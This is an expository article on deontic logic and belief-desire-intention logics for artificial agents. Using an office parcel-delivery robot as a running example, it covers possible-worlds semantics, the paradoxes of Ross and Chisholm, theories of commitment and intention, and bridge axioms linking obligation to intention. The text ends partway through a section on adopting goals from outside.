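# Logics of obligation and intention for artificial agents

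## What do logics of belief, goals, intention and obligation express?

Deontic logic studies obligation, permission and prohibition. BDI (belief, desire and intention) logics describe the states of mind that lead an agent to act. Both are modal logics, which put an operator in front of an ordinary sentence p, so that O p means "it is obligatory that p" and B p means "the agent believes that p". Axioms and rules determine which sentences follow from others.

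Logics of obligation and intention both began in philosophy. Ernst Mally published a symbolic system for "ought" in 1926, but the modern field dates from a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. BDI logics descend from Michael Bratman's theory of planning, which treats an intention as a commitment that can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. Computer scientists turned that theory into logic around 1990. An artificial agent that works among people has both aims and rules to follow, and a designer who wants to state how the two should fit together needs both vocabularies.

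### The parcel robot

An office robot carries mail between floors. At nine o'clock its manager tells it to deliver a parcel to the fourth floor by noon. The robot registers the command, plans a route by the lift and sets off. It doesn't know that the lift is out of order, and at noon the parcel is still on the ground floor. In the afternoon the manager asks whether the parcel arrived on time.

Let d stand for "the parcel arrives by noon" and l for "the lift works". With ¬ for "not", the morning looks like this:

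- O d: the parcel ought to arrive by noon.
- B O d: the robot believes that it ought to.
- G d and I d: the robot has the goal, and the intention, that it arrives by noon.
- B l, although ¬l: the robot believes, wrongly, that the lift works.
- ¬d: the parcel does not in fact arrive by noon.

Operators can stack, as in B O d, which says that the robot believes d is obligatory. This formula is independent of O d. If the manager's message had never reached the robot, O d would still hold but B O d would not. The robot can also be wrong about what happened. If it believes d because it miscounted the floors and left the parcel on the third, its "yes" to the afternoon's question is honest but false.

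### One device, several operators

A truth table is enough for "not" and "and". It is no use for O, since knowing that d is false settles nothing about whether d is obligatory. The usual remedy, which owes most to Saul Kripke's work of around 1960, is to look at other ways things might be. A model consists of a set of possible worlds, a list of the basic sentences true at each, and an accessibility relation R that links worlds to worlds. Writing □ for any operator of this family, the truth condition is:

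□φ is true at world w if and only if φ is true at every world v with w R v.

Modal operators differ only in their accessibility relation, R. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, 2003) states generally that this relation determines the nature of the modal logic. A model with four worlds is enough to illustrate this.

| World | Parcel arrives by noon (d) | Lift works (l) |
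|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | no |
| w3 | no | yes |
| w4 (actual) | no | no |

In w2 the robot gets the parcel upstairs another way, say by a ramp. We now give each operator its own relation and evaluate at w4.

| Operator | Worlds accessible from w4 | Why these | Result at w4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | w1, w3 | they fit what the robot takes to be true | B l; neither B d nor B ¬d |
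| G | w1 | the robot has chosen it from its belief worlds | G d |
| I | w1 | the robot has committed itself to it | I d |
| O | w1, w2 | every requirement is met there | O d; neither O l nor O ¬l |

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff 1991) uses the same truth condition for belief, goal and intention and changes only the accessibility relation. Its worlds are richer than the ones here, since each is a tree of possible futures. Without time, a goal and an intention look the same, as the table shows, because an intention differs from a goal largely in its persistence over time.

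The table omits the awkward fact that G l also holds at w4. The robot has the "goal" that the lift works merely because it believes that the lift works and all its goal worlds are belief worlds. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) report in *BDI Logics* that Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque accept this consequence in their early system, where they take the operator to mean something like "what the agent's chosen worlds contain". Rao and Georgeff define their relations so that it does not follow.

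### The axioms

Two principles hold for every operator with this truth condition, whatever the relation.

Axiom **K** is □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). If "φ implies ψ" and φ are both true at all accessible worlds, then so is ψ.

**Necessitation:** if φ is a theorem, so is □φ. A theorem is true at every world, hence at every accessible one.

In a normal modal logic of belief, a robot believes every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it believes, which no machine with finite computing time does. In a normal modal logic of obligation, every tautology is obligatory. One therefore cannot consistently say that nothing is obligatory, though one might well want to say it of a universe without agents. Most logicians accept these consequences to keep the system simple.

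The remaining axioms depend on the shape of the relation.

Axiom **D**, □φ → ¬□¬φ, holds when the accessibility relation is serial, meaning that at least one world is accessible from each world. If □φ and □¬φ both held at a world w, then φ and ¬φ would both have to be true at some world v accessible from w, which is impossible. D therefore rules out conflicting obligations and conflicting goals. Rao and Georgeff want this for goals because an agent's desires may conflict, but its goals are desires it has chosen so that they are consistent.

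Belief usually gets D and two more:

Under axiom **4** (B φ → B B φ), an agent that believes something believes that it believes it. The accessibility relation must be transitive, meaning that if v is accessible from w and u from v, then u is accessible from w.

Under axiom 5 (¬B φ → B ¬B φ), an agent that does not believe φ believes that it does not believe φ. The accessibility relation must be Euclidean, meaning that if v and u are both accessible from w, then u is accessible from v.

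Together with K, these axioms make up KD45, which Meyer and colleagues call the standard logic of belief. The robot's beliefs satisfy KD45 if its belief worlds are w1 and w3 in all four worlds. The robot has no opinion yet on whether the parcel will arrive, and it believes that it has no opinion.

KD45 omits the axiom T, □φ → φ, which holds when every world is accessible from itself. Knowledge obeys T because nobody can know a falsehood, but a logic of belief should leave T out so that it can represent the robot being wrong about the lift.

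### Obligations that go unmet

T has to fail for obligation as well. At w4, O d is true because d holds at w1 and w2, but ¬d is also true. These are consistent because w4 is not among its own acceptable worlds. The same feature of the model permits mistaken beliefs and breaches of duty. Mally's 1926 system did not allow for such breaches, since it had as a theorem that whatever ought to be the case is the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, Mally accepted this result reluctantly because he could find no fault in the premises.

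This difference has practical consequences for software. In *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum separate hard constraints from soft ones. The rule that a person's age never goes down is a hard constraint on a personnel database, so a record that breaks it is an error. The rule that borrowers return library books within three weeks is a soft constraint, because borrowers do keep books too long, and a library system has to be able to record this and attach a consequence, which in their example is a two-dollar fine. A designer who wrote the robot's deadline as a hard constraint would in effect delete w3 and w4 from the model, which could then no longer describe the afternoon.

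In the 1950s, Alan Anderson and Stig Kanger independently defined obligation in terms of its violation. Their approach adds to ordinary modal logic a constant v, meaning "some violation has occurred", and defines O φ as □(¬φ → v), which says that necessarily, if φ fails, there is a violation. A further axiom, ¬□v, ensures that violation is never inevitable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), this reproduces all the theorems of the system that became standard. It also yields "ought implies can", because some possible world is free of violations and every obligation is met there.

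### Standard deontic logic and the letter in the fire

Von Wright's starting point in 1951 was an analogy. "Permitted" relates to "obligatory" as "possible" relates to "necessary", so that P φ can abbreviate ¬O ¬φ, and "forbidden", F φ, can abbreviate O ¬φ. His own system was a little weaker than its successor. As McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, explain, he applied the operators to actions and not to propositions, so that they could not stack, and he rejected necessitation because he did not want obligatory tautologies. Once possible-worlds models were available, logicians settled on K, D and necessitation for an operator on propositions. That is standard deontic logic, in which O φ means that φ holds in all ideal worlds. ("Ideal" is a slightly grand word for it. The worlds need only be ones where nobody breaches a requirement.)

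The Danish legal theorist Alf Ross found the best-known oddity in 1941, before the system existed. Let m stand for "you mail the letter" and b for "you burn the letter".

1. m → (m ∨ b), a tautology, with ∨ for "or".
2. O(m → (m ∨ b)), from 1 by necessitation.
3. O m → O(m ∨ b), from 2 by K.
4. O m, by assumption.
5. O(m ∨ b), from 3 and 4.

If obligation passes to logical consequences, then "you ought to mail the letter" implies "you ought to mail it or burn it". One reply is that this seems wrong only because of a confusion about English. The English sentence suggests a free choice, while the formula means only that you do one or the other in every ideal world, which is true because you mail the letter in all of them. Hector-Neri Castañeda added that nobody who knew the stronger statement would bother to make the weaker one. Others, including Frank Jackson and Lou Goble, think the problem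 is real and reject the rule. The same rule lets us infer "Smith ought to have been robbed" from "Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed", which is harder to explain by the meaning of "or".

In Ross's paradox, an obligation to mail a letter entails an obligation to mail or burn it. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum hold that this is harmless in system specification if the obligation operator O is read as "ideally". That seems right for a system that checks only for breaches, because burning the letter still breaches the obligation to mail it. It is less clearly right for a system that gives credit for each obligation fulfilled, because a robot that burned the letter would get credit for fulfilling the obligation to mail or burn it. The same problem can arise for intention, because the derivation uses only K and necessitation. In a logic where intention obeys both, a robot that intends to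 mail the letter also intends to mail or burn it.

### What to do after a breach

Roderick Chisholm's 1963 paradox is more serious. In his example, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. The robot's office has similar rules. Let n be "the robot sends a notice of delay".

1. O d. The parcel ought to arrive by noon.
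2. O(d → ¬n). It ought to be that if it arrives by noon, the robot sends no notice of delay.
3. ¬d → O n. If it does not arrive by noon, the robot ought to send one.
4. ¬d. It does not arrive by noon.

Statements 1 and 2 give O ¬n by K, while 3 and 4 give O n by ordinary logic. These two conclusions are inconsistent under D, although nobody in the office would find the four statements inconsistent.

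Writing the two conditionals in the same form removes the contradiction, but it makes one of the office's rules an empty consequence of another line. If the third line becomes O(¬d → n), it follows from O d, because "if not d, then n" is trivially true in every world where d is true. If the second becomes d → O ¬n, it follows from ¬d for a similar reason.

Giving up D does not help much, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists the problems that remain. The robot still has contradictory duties, which the four sentences do not suggest. Worse, given K and necessitation, O n and O ¬n together imply that everything is obligatory, because a contradiction implies everything. O d and O n also imply O(d ∧ n), which means the robot ought to deliver the parcel on time and also send a notice that it is late. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity.

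This is the only paradox that Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum refuse to dismiss. In their software version, there should be no error, but if there is one, there should be a warning. Any system that must recover from its failures needs rules of this kind.

The most common response replaces "if" and O with a single two-place operator. O(ψ | φ), read "given φ, it ought to be that ψ", is true when the best φ-worlds are all ψ-worlds. If on-time delivery without a notice ranks first, late delivery with a notice second, and late delivery without one last, then O d, O(¬n | d), O(n | ¬d) and ¬d can all be true together, and none follows from the rest. However, ¬d and O(n | ¬d) no longer yield plain O n, so the rule seems never to require the robot to do anything. Many logicians therefore allow this inference once ¬d is settled. After noon, the robot can no longer deliver on time, so only late worlds remain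 to compare, and it ought to send the notice.

That works for this office, but McNamara and Prakken point out that it fails for Chisholm's own case, where the time to tell the neighbours comes while the agent can still go. José Carmo and Andrew Jones respond by treating the agent's decisions as fixed, along with whatever it is too late to change. On their account, what an agent actually ought to do depends partly on what it intends.

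### Norm, obligation, compliance, obedience

"When the manager sets a deadline for a parcel, the robot meets it" is a norm. It is general and conditional, and on a widespread view it is neither true nor false. Once the manager sets the deadline at noon, an obligation follows from the norm, namely that the parcel ought to arrive by noon. The formula O d describes that obligation, so it can be true or false. A colleague who says "the robot has until one o'clock" is mistaken, whereas the manager who said "noon" was setting the deadline, not describing it. Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, distinguishes norms from obligations in its notation. It represents each norm as a pair of a condition and a requirement, takes the facts as input, and produces obligations as output.

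Computer scientists do not always use "obligation" this way. In AGENT-0, Yoav Shoham's agent programming language of 1993, an obligation is a commitment that one agent makes to another, and a decision is an obligation to oneself. Mascardi and colleagues list among its assumptions that agents are aware of their obligations and commit only to what they believe they can do. O d, by contrast, can be true without the robot being aware of it. If the robot comes to believe that it has the obligation, and makes d its goal for that reason, the obligation is an adopted obligation.

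Compliance requires only that behaviour match the requirement, whatever brought it about. It is written O d ∧ d, meaning that d is obligatory and d is true. This formula is also true if a passing clerk carries the parcel upstairs at eleven, so excluding that case requires an extra operator for "the robot sees to it that". Obedience further requires that the robot do what the manager commanded because the manager commanded it.

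| What happens (O d holds throughout) | Adopted | Complied | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message never arrives, but the robot's usual round takes the parcel up at eleven | no | yes | no |
| The robot sets out because it ought to, and the lift fails | yes | no | no |
| The robot hears the command, but delivers only to clear a full shelf | no | yes | no |
| The robot delivers because the manager told it to | yes | yes | yes |

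Every formula available so far (O d, B O d, G d and d) can be true of both the robot clearing its shelf and the robot acting on the command. The robots differ in why G d holds, which no combination of these operators expresses. A logic of adoption or obedience has to represent this reason by other means, such as the order in which the attitudes arose or what the robot would have done had the manager said nothing.

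## What does it mean, formally, for an agent to intend something?

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman starts from the fact that agents have limited time to think. They can't work out the best course of action at every moment, so they make some decisions early and act on them later. An intention is a decision of this kind. A desire to have the parcel upstairs is only one influence on what the robot does next, whereas an intention to take it there controls what the robot does unless something intervenes.

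An agent that intends to do something has settled the question of whether to do it, so it tends not to reconsider. It still has to find a means. A robot that intends to deliver a parcel must work out how, and once it has decided on the lift it can stop thinking about the ramp. Intentions also rule out options. A robot that intends to be on the fourth floor at half past eleven should turn down an errand in the basement for the same time. Meyer and colleagues note that this constraint is less strict than it looks. Suppose the robot believes that it will be charging at eleven, but only because it had nothing else to do then. It can still accept an errand at eleven, even though the errand conflicts with that belief, because accepting it removes the belief.

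On Bratman's account, agents give up an intention when they have achieved it, when they believe they can't achieve it, or when they abandon a further intention that it served. Much of the logical work since 1990 has gone into formalizing these conditions.

### Building intention out of goals

In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) define intention in terms of belief, goals, time and action. This is a surprising way to formalise Bratman's theory, because he argued against reducing intention to other attitudes, but it forces them to spell out when an agent may drop a goal.

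In their models, a possible world is a single sequence of events. "Later φ" means that φ is false now and true at some later moment, and "never φ" means that φ is false now and from now on. The robot's d, "the parcel arrives by noon", doesn't suit this notation because it doesn't change from false to true during the morning. We can instead use e, "the parcel is on the fourth floor and it is not past noon". At nine o'clock e is false, and "later e" is equivalent to d.

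*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) lays out the definitions in order, starting at the lowest level with the chosen goal, G φ. The agent may choose only from worlds compatible with its beliefs, which is Cohen and Levesque's realism constraint. This constraint makes B φ → G φ valid, so the robot, which believes that the lift works, also has the odd "goal" that the lift works.

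An achievement goal excludes such cases:

AG φ = B ¬φ ∧ G later φ

The agent believes that φ is false and has chosen worlds in which it becomes true. The robot believes that the lift works, so l can't be one of its achievement goals. But an achievement goal has no staying power, and a robot could have AG e at nine and lose it a minute later. Hence the persistent goal:

PG φ = AG φ, and G later φ remains true until B φ or B never φ

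At nine the robot's belief worlds are w1 and w3. The lift works in both, but the parcel arrives only in w1. The robot chooses w1, so it has AG e. If it then finds the lift dead, its belief worlds become w2 and w4. If PG e held at nine, it must now choose w2, where it gets the parcel up by the ramp. It gives up only when it comes to believe that the ramp is blocked too, or that noon has passed. A robot that miscounts the floors and leaves the parcel on the third also stops, because it believes e, and the facts about the parcel affect its choice only through its beliefs.

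### Commitment relative to a condition

A robot with a plain persistent goal goes on carrying the parcel upstairs after the manager has cancelled the delivery, since a cancelled delivery is neither done nor impossible. (Cohen and Levesque call this kind of commitment fanatical.) Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, write the definition with an extra condition q, which they describe as a reason the agent may have for keeping the goal:

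PG(φ, q) = AG φ, and G later φ remains true until B φ or B never φ or B ¬q

Let q be "the manager wants the parcel upstairs by noon". When the cancellation reaches the robot at ten, the robot comes to believe ¬q and is free to put the parcel down.

The condition depends only on the robot's beliefs. If the manager cancels but the message gets lost, the commitment stands even though q is false. If a colleague wrongly tells the robot that the delivery is off, and the robot believes it, the commitment lapses even though q is true. For the condition to be met, the robot has to believe ¬q, not merely stop believing q.

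A robot that believes ¬q may drop the goal but doesn't have to, whereas it must drop the goal if it believes that e is already true or never will be. If it comes to believe e, realism implies G e, so e is already true in all its chosen worlds and G later e is false. If it comes to believe never e, realism implies G never e, so G later e is also false. But B ¬q implies only G ¬q, which is compatible with G later e. A robot that learns of the cancellation and delivers the parcel anyway therefore still satisfies PG(e, q).

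Finally, q need not be the robot's reason for the goal, despite the description. The formula doesn't require the robot to have believed q at the start, or to have adopted the goal because of q. PG φ implies PG(φ, q) for every q, because a goal that lasts until the robot believes φ or never φ also lasts until it believes one of those or ¬q. So the fanatical robot is committed to the delivery relative to the manager's wishes, but also relative to any unrelated proposition, such as one about the price of tea. And because a world is a single line of events, a robot that would have stopped on hearing of a cancellation, but never hears of one and keeps its goal to the end, satisfies plain PG e just as the fanatical robot does. Replacing q with O d gives a first approximation to an adopted obligation, but the obligation likewise need not be the robot's reason for the goal.

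Most often q is itself a goal, and the condition ties a means to its end. The robot is committed to e, and committed to carrying the parcel relative to still having e as an achievement goal. If the robot sees a clerk take the parcel up at eleven, it loses the achievement goal, knows this, and may drop its commitment to carrying the parcel. This is Bratman's third way of giving up an intention. Meyer and colleagues' example is a student who comes home at night without a key, plans to climb the wall, and drops the plan when somebody else opens the door.

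An intention is a persistent goal to have knowingly done something oneself. The 1990 journal article defines intending an action as having a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. Levesque and colleagues require the agent to believe throughout the action that it is doing it. To intend a state of affairs, an agent must be committed to having brought it about by its own action, while expecting to bring it about. If the clerk takes the parcel upstairs, this therefore satisfies the robot's persistent goal that the parcel be upstairs, but not its intention to deliver it.

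| Attitude | What it adds | When the agent may drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen goal, G φ | φ holds in all chosen worlds | at any time, unless it believes φ |
| Achievement goal, AG φ | it believes φ is false now | at any time |
| Persistent goal, PG φ | the goal lasts | once it believes φ or never φ |
| Relative persistent goal, PG(φ, q) | a condition q | also once it believes ¬q |
| Intention | the agent is to do it itself, knowingly | as for the persistent goal it consists of |

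Meyer and colleagues simplify the last step to a persistent goal plus a belief that one will eventually bring φ about. At nine o'clock the robot has no belief either way about whether the parcel will arrive, since w3 is one of its belief worlds, so under this definition it doesn't intend to deliver. Cohen and Levesque put the belief inside the goal, so their robot is committed to reaching a moment at which it acts with that belief, but it needn't have the belief yet.

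### Intention as a primitive

Rao and Georgeff represent intention with a primitive operator. Each world in their model is a tree whose branches represent what the agent could choose to do, while separate trees represent what it doesn't know. So w1 and w3 can become branches of a tree in which the lift works, and w2 and w4 branches of a tree in which it doesn't. A formula about the future is *optional* if it holds on at least one branch from the present, and *inevitable* if it holds on all of them.

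For every tree compatible with the agent's beliefs, there must be a goal tree made up of some of its branches, and for every goal tree, an intention tree made up of some of the goal tree's branches. The robot starts from a tree in which the lift works, keeps the branches on which the parcel arrives, and commits to those on which it takes the lift. Rao and Georgeff call the link between beliefs and goals strong realism. It requires an agent whose goal is that φ be optional to believe that φ is optional. The robot must therefore believe that there is a way to deliver the parcel, but it need not believe that it will succeed.

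The terminology is inconsistent, since Meyer and colleagues also use "strong realism" for Cohen and Levesque's B φ → G φ, which is roughly the converse of this principle. They contrast it with David Sadek's weak realism, in which the chosen worlds need only overlap with the belief worlds. Then B φ → ¬G ¬φ holds, because φ is true in any world the two sets share. An agent therefore may not aim at the opposite of what it believes, though it need not aim at everything it believes.

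Rao and Georgeff treat commitment separately, with axioms for how an agent's intentions, such as the intention that φ inevitably come about, change over time.

- If it is blindly committed, it keeps the intention until it believes φ.
- If it is single-minded, it keeps the intention until it believes φ or no longer believes that φ is an option.
- If it is open-minded, it keeps the intention until it believes φ or no longer has the option of φ among its goals.

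If the manager cancels a task, a single-minded robot carries on, while an open-minded one may stop. Rao and Georgeff equate Cohen and Levesque's fanatical commitment with single-mindedness, and their relative commitment with open-mindedness, provided the agent's beliefs are true.

The match isn't exact. Suppose the robot hears that the lift and the ramp *may* both be out of order. Cohen and Levesque's fanatical robot must go and try, because it doesn't believe that delivery is impossible. Rao and Georgeff's robot now has a belief tree with no branch on which the parcel arrives, so it can't have delivery as a goal or intend it. For an office errand, going to look seems the better policy. The same constraint oddly requires a blindly committed robot to keep believing that there is a way, however many lifts fail, until it believes that it has succeeded.

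Rao and Georgeff prove that the agent will eventually believe φ. Its intention lasts either until it believes φ or forever, and another of their axioms excludes intentions that last forever. If the agent's beliefs are true, φ also comes about. Rao and Georgeff themselves point out that this theorem is flawed because it holds whether or not the agent ever acts on its intentions. They then prove a better one, about a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and doesn't forget where those actions lead.

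Branching time resolves an older puzzle. In Drew McDermott's story of Little Nell, a rescuer intends to save her, infers that she will be safe, and drops the intention because there is nothing left to do. With branching time, the rescuer believes only that she is safe in some possible future, and so has no reason to drop the intention.

KARO (for knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities) is a later logic that handles persistence without referring to the whole future. It represents commitments as entries on an agenda, with "commit" and "uncommit" as actions that change it. An agent can commit to a plan if it knows that the plan is within its power and leads to one of its goals, and it can't uncommit while this remains so. This is closer to something one could program. The drawback is that, on the definitions Meyer and colleagues give, the parcel robot can't commit itself to delivering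 by lift. Knowledge must be true, and since the lift is broken, the robot only believes that it could deliver that way.

### Must the patient intend the pain?

A patient intends to have a tooth filled (f) and is certain that this will hurt (p). By Bratman's standards she doesn't intend the pain, because she makes no plans to bring it about, can take a painkiller without going against anything she intends, and won't try again to feel pain if the filling turns out to be painless. Designers have reason to care about this distinction. If a robot intended every effect it expected, and it expected its trip to delay people waiting for the lift, it would have to try again to delay people if nobody was waiting.

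In Cohen and Levesque's system the chosen goals fail the test:

1. B(f → p), by assumption.
2. G(f → p), from 1 by realism.
3. G f, by assumption.
4. G p, from 2 and 3 by K.

They use persistence to explain why the patient doesn't intend the pain. If she hears of a new anaesthetic and stops believing that fillings hurt, she can drop the goal of pain while keeping the goal of the filling. She drops it without believing either that she has had the pain or that she never will, so it wasn't a persistent goal. Rao and Georgeff object that this works only if she does change her mind. If she believes at every moment that fillings hurt, the goal of pain lasts as long as the goal of the filling. As with q, the problem is that a single line of events includes what she goes on to believe, but not what she would have done if she had believed something else.

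Rao and Georgeff's own solution relies on the fact that strong realism requires a matching goal tree for every belief tree but also allows goal trees that match no belief tree. If the patient has an extra goal tree in which the dentist fills the tooth painlessly, then f holds in all her goal trees but p doesn't hold in all of them, however firmly and however long she believes that fillings hurt. A goal tree with a broken lift likewise removes the robot's "goal" that the lift works. But some of the patient's goal trees are then situations she considers impossible, so it's no longer clear that a goal tree represents something she is aiming at.

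This means she need not intend what she believes follows from the filling, but she still intends whatever follows from it logically. Intention still obeys K and necessitation, so Ross's problem with the letter remains. Rao and Georgeff mention the option of giving up both rules. Meyer and colleagues report a similar proposal by Su and colleagues, who change the semantics of Cohen and Levesque's goal operator so that an agent can have a conjunction as a goal without having each conjunct as a goal.

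### Objections, repairs and working programs

In 1992 Munindar Singh derived some undesirable consequences of Cohen and Levesque's theory. One, which resembles the fault in Rao and Georgeff's theorem, is that under certain assumptions persistent goals come true without the agent doing anything about them. Another is that a robot that has just deliberately pressed the lift button can't intend to press it again, because a persistent goal requires believing that the thing is not yet done, and the robot believes it has done it. The robot also can't easily pursue two errands at once, because it would have to know in advance how their steps interleave.

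Creel and colleagues repair the theory by having agents intend an action for the sake of an outcome. A lumberjack's second chop is the same type of action as his first, but he intends it to make the cut deeper. They also distinguish a weak intention, which doesn't require a complete plan, from a strong one, in which the agent believes it is about to carry out a plan that will work. They acknowledge that part of the side-effect problem remains.

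A more general defence is that Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a specification for designers, not a logic for agents to reason with. Creel (2005) stresses this in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, an earlier thesis with the same title. The defence helps against the complaint that no real agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. It doesn't help with the lift button, because even a specification should allow an agent to press a button twice intentionally, and theirs doesn't.

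Researchers disagree about whether designers have used these logics as specifications. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017), in *BDI logics for BDI architectures*, conclude that the logics and the programs developed separately and that neither enriched the other. They add that there is still no agreed logic of intention, and little work connecting intention with planning and belief revision. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan (2020), in their survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, are more positive and describe semantic innovations that led to new features in architectures and languages. The details support Herzig and colleagues, at least on commitment. In many BDI programs an intention is a stack of partly executed plans, and AgentSpeak, one of the best-known languages, allows an agent to drop the whole stack when a step fails, even if there is another way to reach the goal. Koen Hindriks and colleagues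 established a close correspondence between the programming language GOAL and Cohen and Levesque's logic, but Meyer and colleagues report that GOAL can't express the persistence of intentions.

Shoham (2010), in *Logics of Intention and the Database Perspective*, proposed starting from computation instead. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) develops this proposal in detail. A planner decides what to do, and a database stores the agent's beliefs and intentions and keeps them coherent. Each intention is a pair of an action and a time. The time matters because an agent can commit to a goal without settling when it will act. In the paper's example, a household robot called Bobby has to cook dinner for seven, puts off the shopping until the last minute, is delayed by an open bridge and finds the shop closed. PG e has the same weakness, since a parcel robot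 can sit still until two minutes to twelve and still have kept its goal all morning.

In this logic an agent may intend an action as long as it doesn't believe that the action's preconditions fail. The parcel robot can intend to take the lift at ten without knowing that the lift works. Based on that intention, it believes that it will be upstairs afterwards, and it can plan from there. If it learns that the lift is broken, it has to drop the intention, the belief about being upstairs, and any other intention that depended on that belief. Van Zee and colleagues give postulates for revising beliefs and intentions together and prove which revision procedures satisfy them.

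Their treatment of preconditions has a strange consequence, which they point out. Bobby intends to buy food and later cleaning equipment, but believes there isn't enough money for both. The two intentions are still coherent if Bobby could rob a bank between the two purchases. If there is no other way to carry out both intentions, the database entails that Bobby will rob the bank, even if Bobby wants above all to avoid doing so.

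A pair like "take the lift, ten o'clock" also doesn't record what the trip is for. *Refinement of intentions* (Herzig, Perrussel and colleagues, 2016) extends Shoham's approach with links from means to ends, so that an agent can refine a high-level intention step by step into actions it can execute. Meyer and colleagues had already identified this kind of refinement as the central part of Bratman's theory missing from Cohen and Levesque's logic. With these links, a database can record that the lift trip serves the delivery, and can drop the trip if the delivery is cancelled. However, the links don't record why the robot intends to deliver the parcel in the first place, because a command is not an end that the delivery serves.

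## When does an obligation become something the agent intends?

The parcel robot ought to deliver by noon, and it intends to. The shortest way to connect these two facts is an axiom:

O φ → I φ

On this axiom, the agent intends whatever is required of it. Formulas that link one operator to another in this way are called bridges.

### Intending whatever is required

In possible-worlds terms, the axiom holds exactly when every intention world is an ideal world. If every intention world is ideal and O φ is true, then φ holds in all ideal worlds and therefore in all intention worlds, so I φ is true. For the converse, suppose some intention world v is not ideal, and let φ be a sentence true in the ideal worlds and nowhere else. Then O φ is true, but I φ is false because φ fails at v.

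In the four-world model of the parcel, the condition holds at w4, where the ideal worlds are w1 and w2 and the only intention world is w1. But if the manager's message gets lost and the robot plans only to recharge, its intention worlds are w1 and w3, since recharging leaves open whether somebody else takes the parcel up. The parcel doesn't arrive in w3, so w3 isn't ideal and the axiom fails. The axiom therefore suits only robots that intend to do what is required even when nobody has told them about it.

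It also has consequences for obligation itself. Suppose that intentions are consistent, so that they obey axiom D.

1. O φ ∧ O ¬φ, by assumption.
2. I φ ∧ I ¬φ, from 1 by the bridge.
3. ¬I ¬φ, from I φ by D.

Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, so obligations can never conflict. Standard deontic logic already has this result, but logicians who want to avoid it must give up the bridge. Dignum, Morley and colleagues (2000), in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, label each obligation with the person to whom the agent owes it. Obligations to one person must be consistent, but an agent may owe φ to one person and ¬φ to another. This fairly describes the robot's trouble if the manager wants the parcel upstairs and the security office wants it kept on the ground floor. The bridge would make that description inconsistent, even though the robot's need for a coherent plan doesn't limit what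 two departments can demand.

Next, suppose that an agent can't intend what it believes impossible. In a model without branching time, this is I φ → ¬B ¬φ. Together with the bridge, it gives O φ → ¬B ¬φ, or equivalently B ¬φ → ¬O φ, so nothing that the agent believes impossible is obligatory.

This is much worse than "ought implies can", which concerns what the agent can actually do. Here the robot would be released from its deadline if it believed a false rumour that the lift and the ramp are both blocked. Nor can any agent know that it is in breach, because O φ ∧ B ¬φ is inconsistent. When the robot sees the parcel on the ground floor at a quarter past twelve, it believes ¬d, and from that moment O d is false.

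Ross's paradox carries over to intentions. A robot that ought to mail a letter also ought to mail it or burn it, so by the bridge from obligation to intention, it intends to mail it or burn it. A normal modal logic of intention already has this fault. But with the bridge, a designer can't fix it by giving up K and necessitation for intention, as Rao and Georgeff suggested, because the logic of obligation still produces the disjunction and the bridge makes it an intention. Likewise, if Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, then it ought to be the case that Smith has been robbed, so Jones intends that Smith has been robbed.

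Some agents could satisfy the axiom. A robot with one manager, a reliable log of commands and no other tasks might come close, and its designer might want it to. But a law of obligation also has to hold for agents that refuse to do what they are obliged to do. Traum and Allen (1994), in *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing*, give the example of a child who has to apologize for hitting her younger brother, although this is contrary to her goals. They conclude that obligations can't be reduced to goals or intentions, and they reject an earlier model in which agents cannot break the social laws their designers define.

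### Weaker bridges

*BDIOCTL* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2003) adds obligation to BDI-CTL, a branching-time logic of belief, desire and intention that descends from Rao and Georgeff's. O φ → I φ is only one of many axioms linking these operators that a designer can add or leave out. Here are four, with their conditions for models without time.

| Bridge | Condition | The robot it describes |
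|---|---|---|
| O φ → I φ | every intention world is ideal | pursues everything required of it |
| O φ → ¬I ¬φ | at least one intention world is ideal | never sets out to breach an obligation |
| O φ → B O φ | every world that is ideal from some belief world is ideal | never misses an obligation |
| B O φ → O φ | every ideal world is ideal from some belief world | never imagines an obligation |

The bridge O φ → ¬I ¬φ is the obligation counterpart of Sadek's weak realism. It allows the robot to recharge all morning, since w1 is both an intention world and an ideal one, and forbids only a plan to keep the parcel downstairs. It still excludes conflicting obligations, because the bridge requires at least one intention world to be ideal, and there would be no ideal worlds if φ and ¬φ were both obligatory. If a designer writes the same bridge for goals and adds Cohen and Levesque's realism, the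 problem about impossibility also returns, because B ¬φ gives G ¬φ, which gives ¬O φ.

The principle O φ → B O φ, that an agent believes φ is obligatory whenever it is, is harder to justify than the similar principles that are common for attitudes. *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (2025), for example, has the axiom that an agent which prefers φ believes that it prefers φ. A preference is the agent's own, but a command comes from outside, and the agent may not have received it. Dignum and colleagues accept that an agent may have an incomplete or incorrect understanding of the norms that apply to it.

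A designer could instead use B O φ → I φ, which says that if the agent believes φ is obligatory, it intends φ. This is a version of enkrasia, and it doesn't require the intention from the robot that never got the message. But no bridge principle of this form specifies why the agent has the intention, so the robot that delivers only to clear a full shelf can satisfy all of them.

### Taking over a goal from outside

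Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi, two cognitive scientists in Rome, treated the step from obligation to action as something that agents can take in different ways. Traum and Allen list three of the strategies that they presented in 1993:

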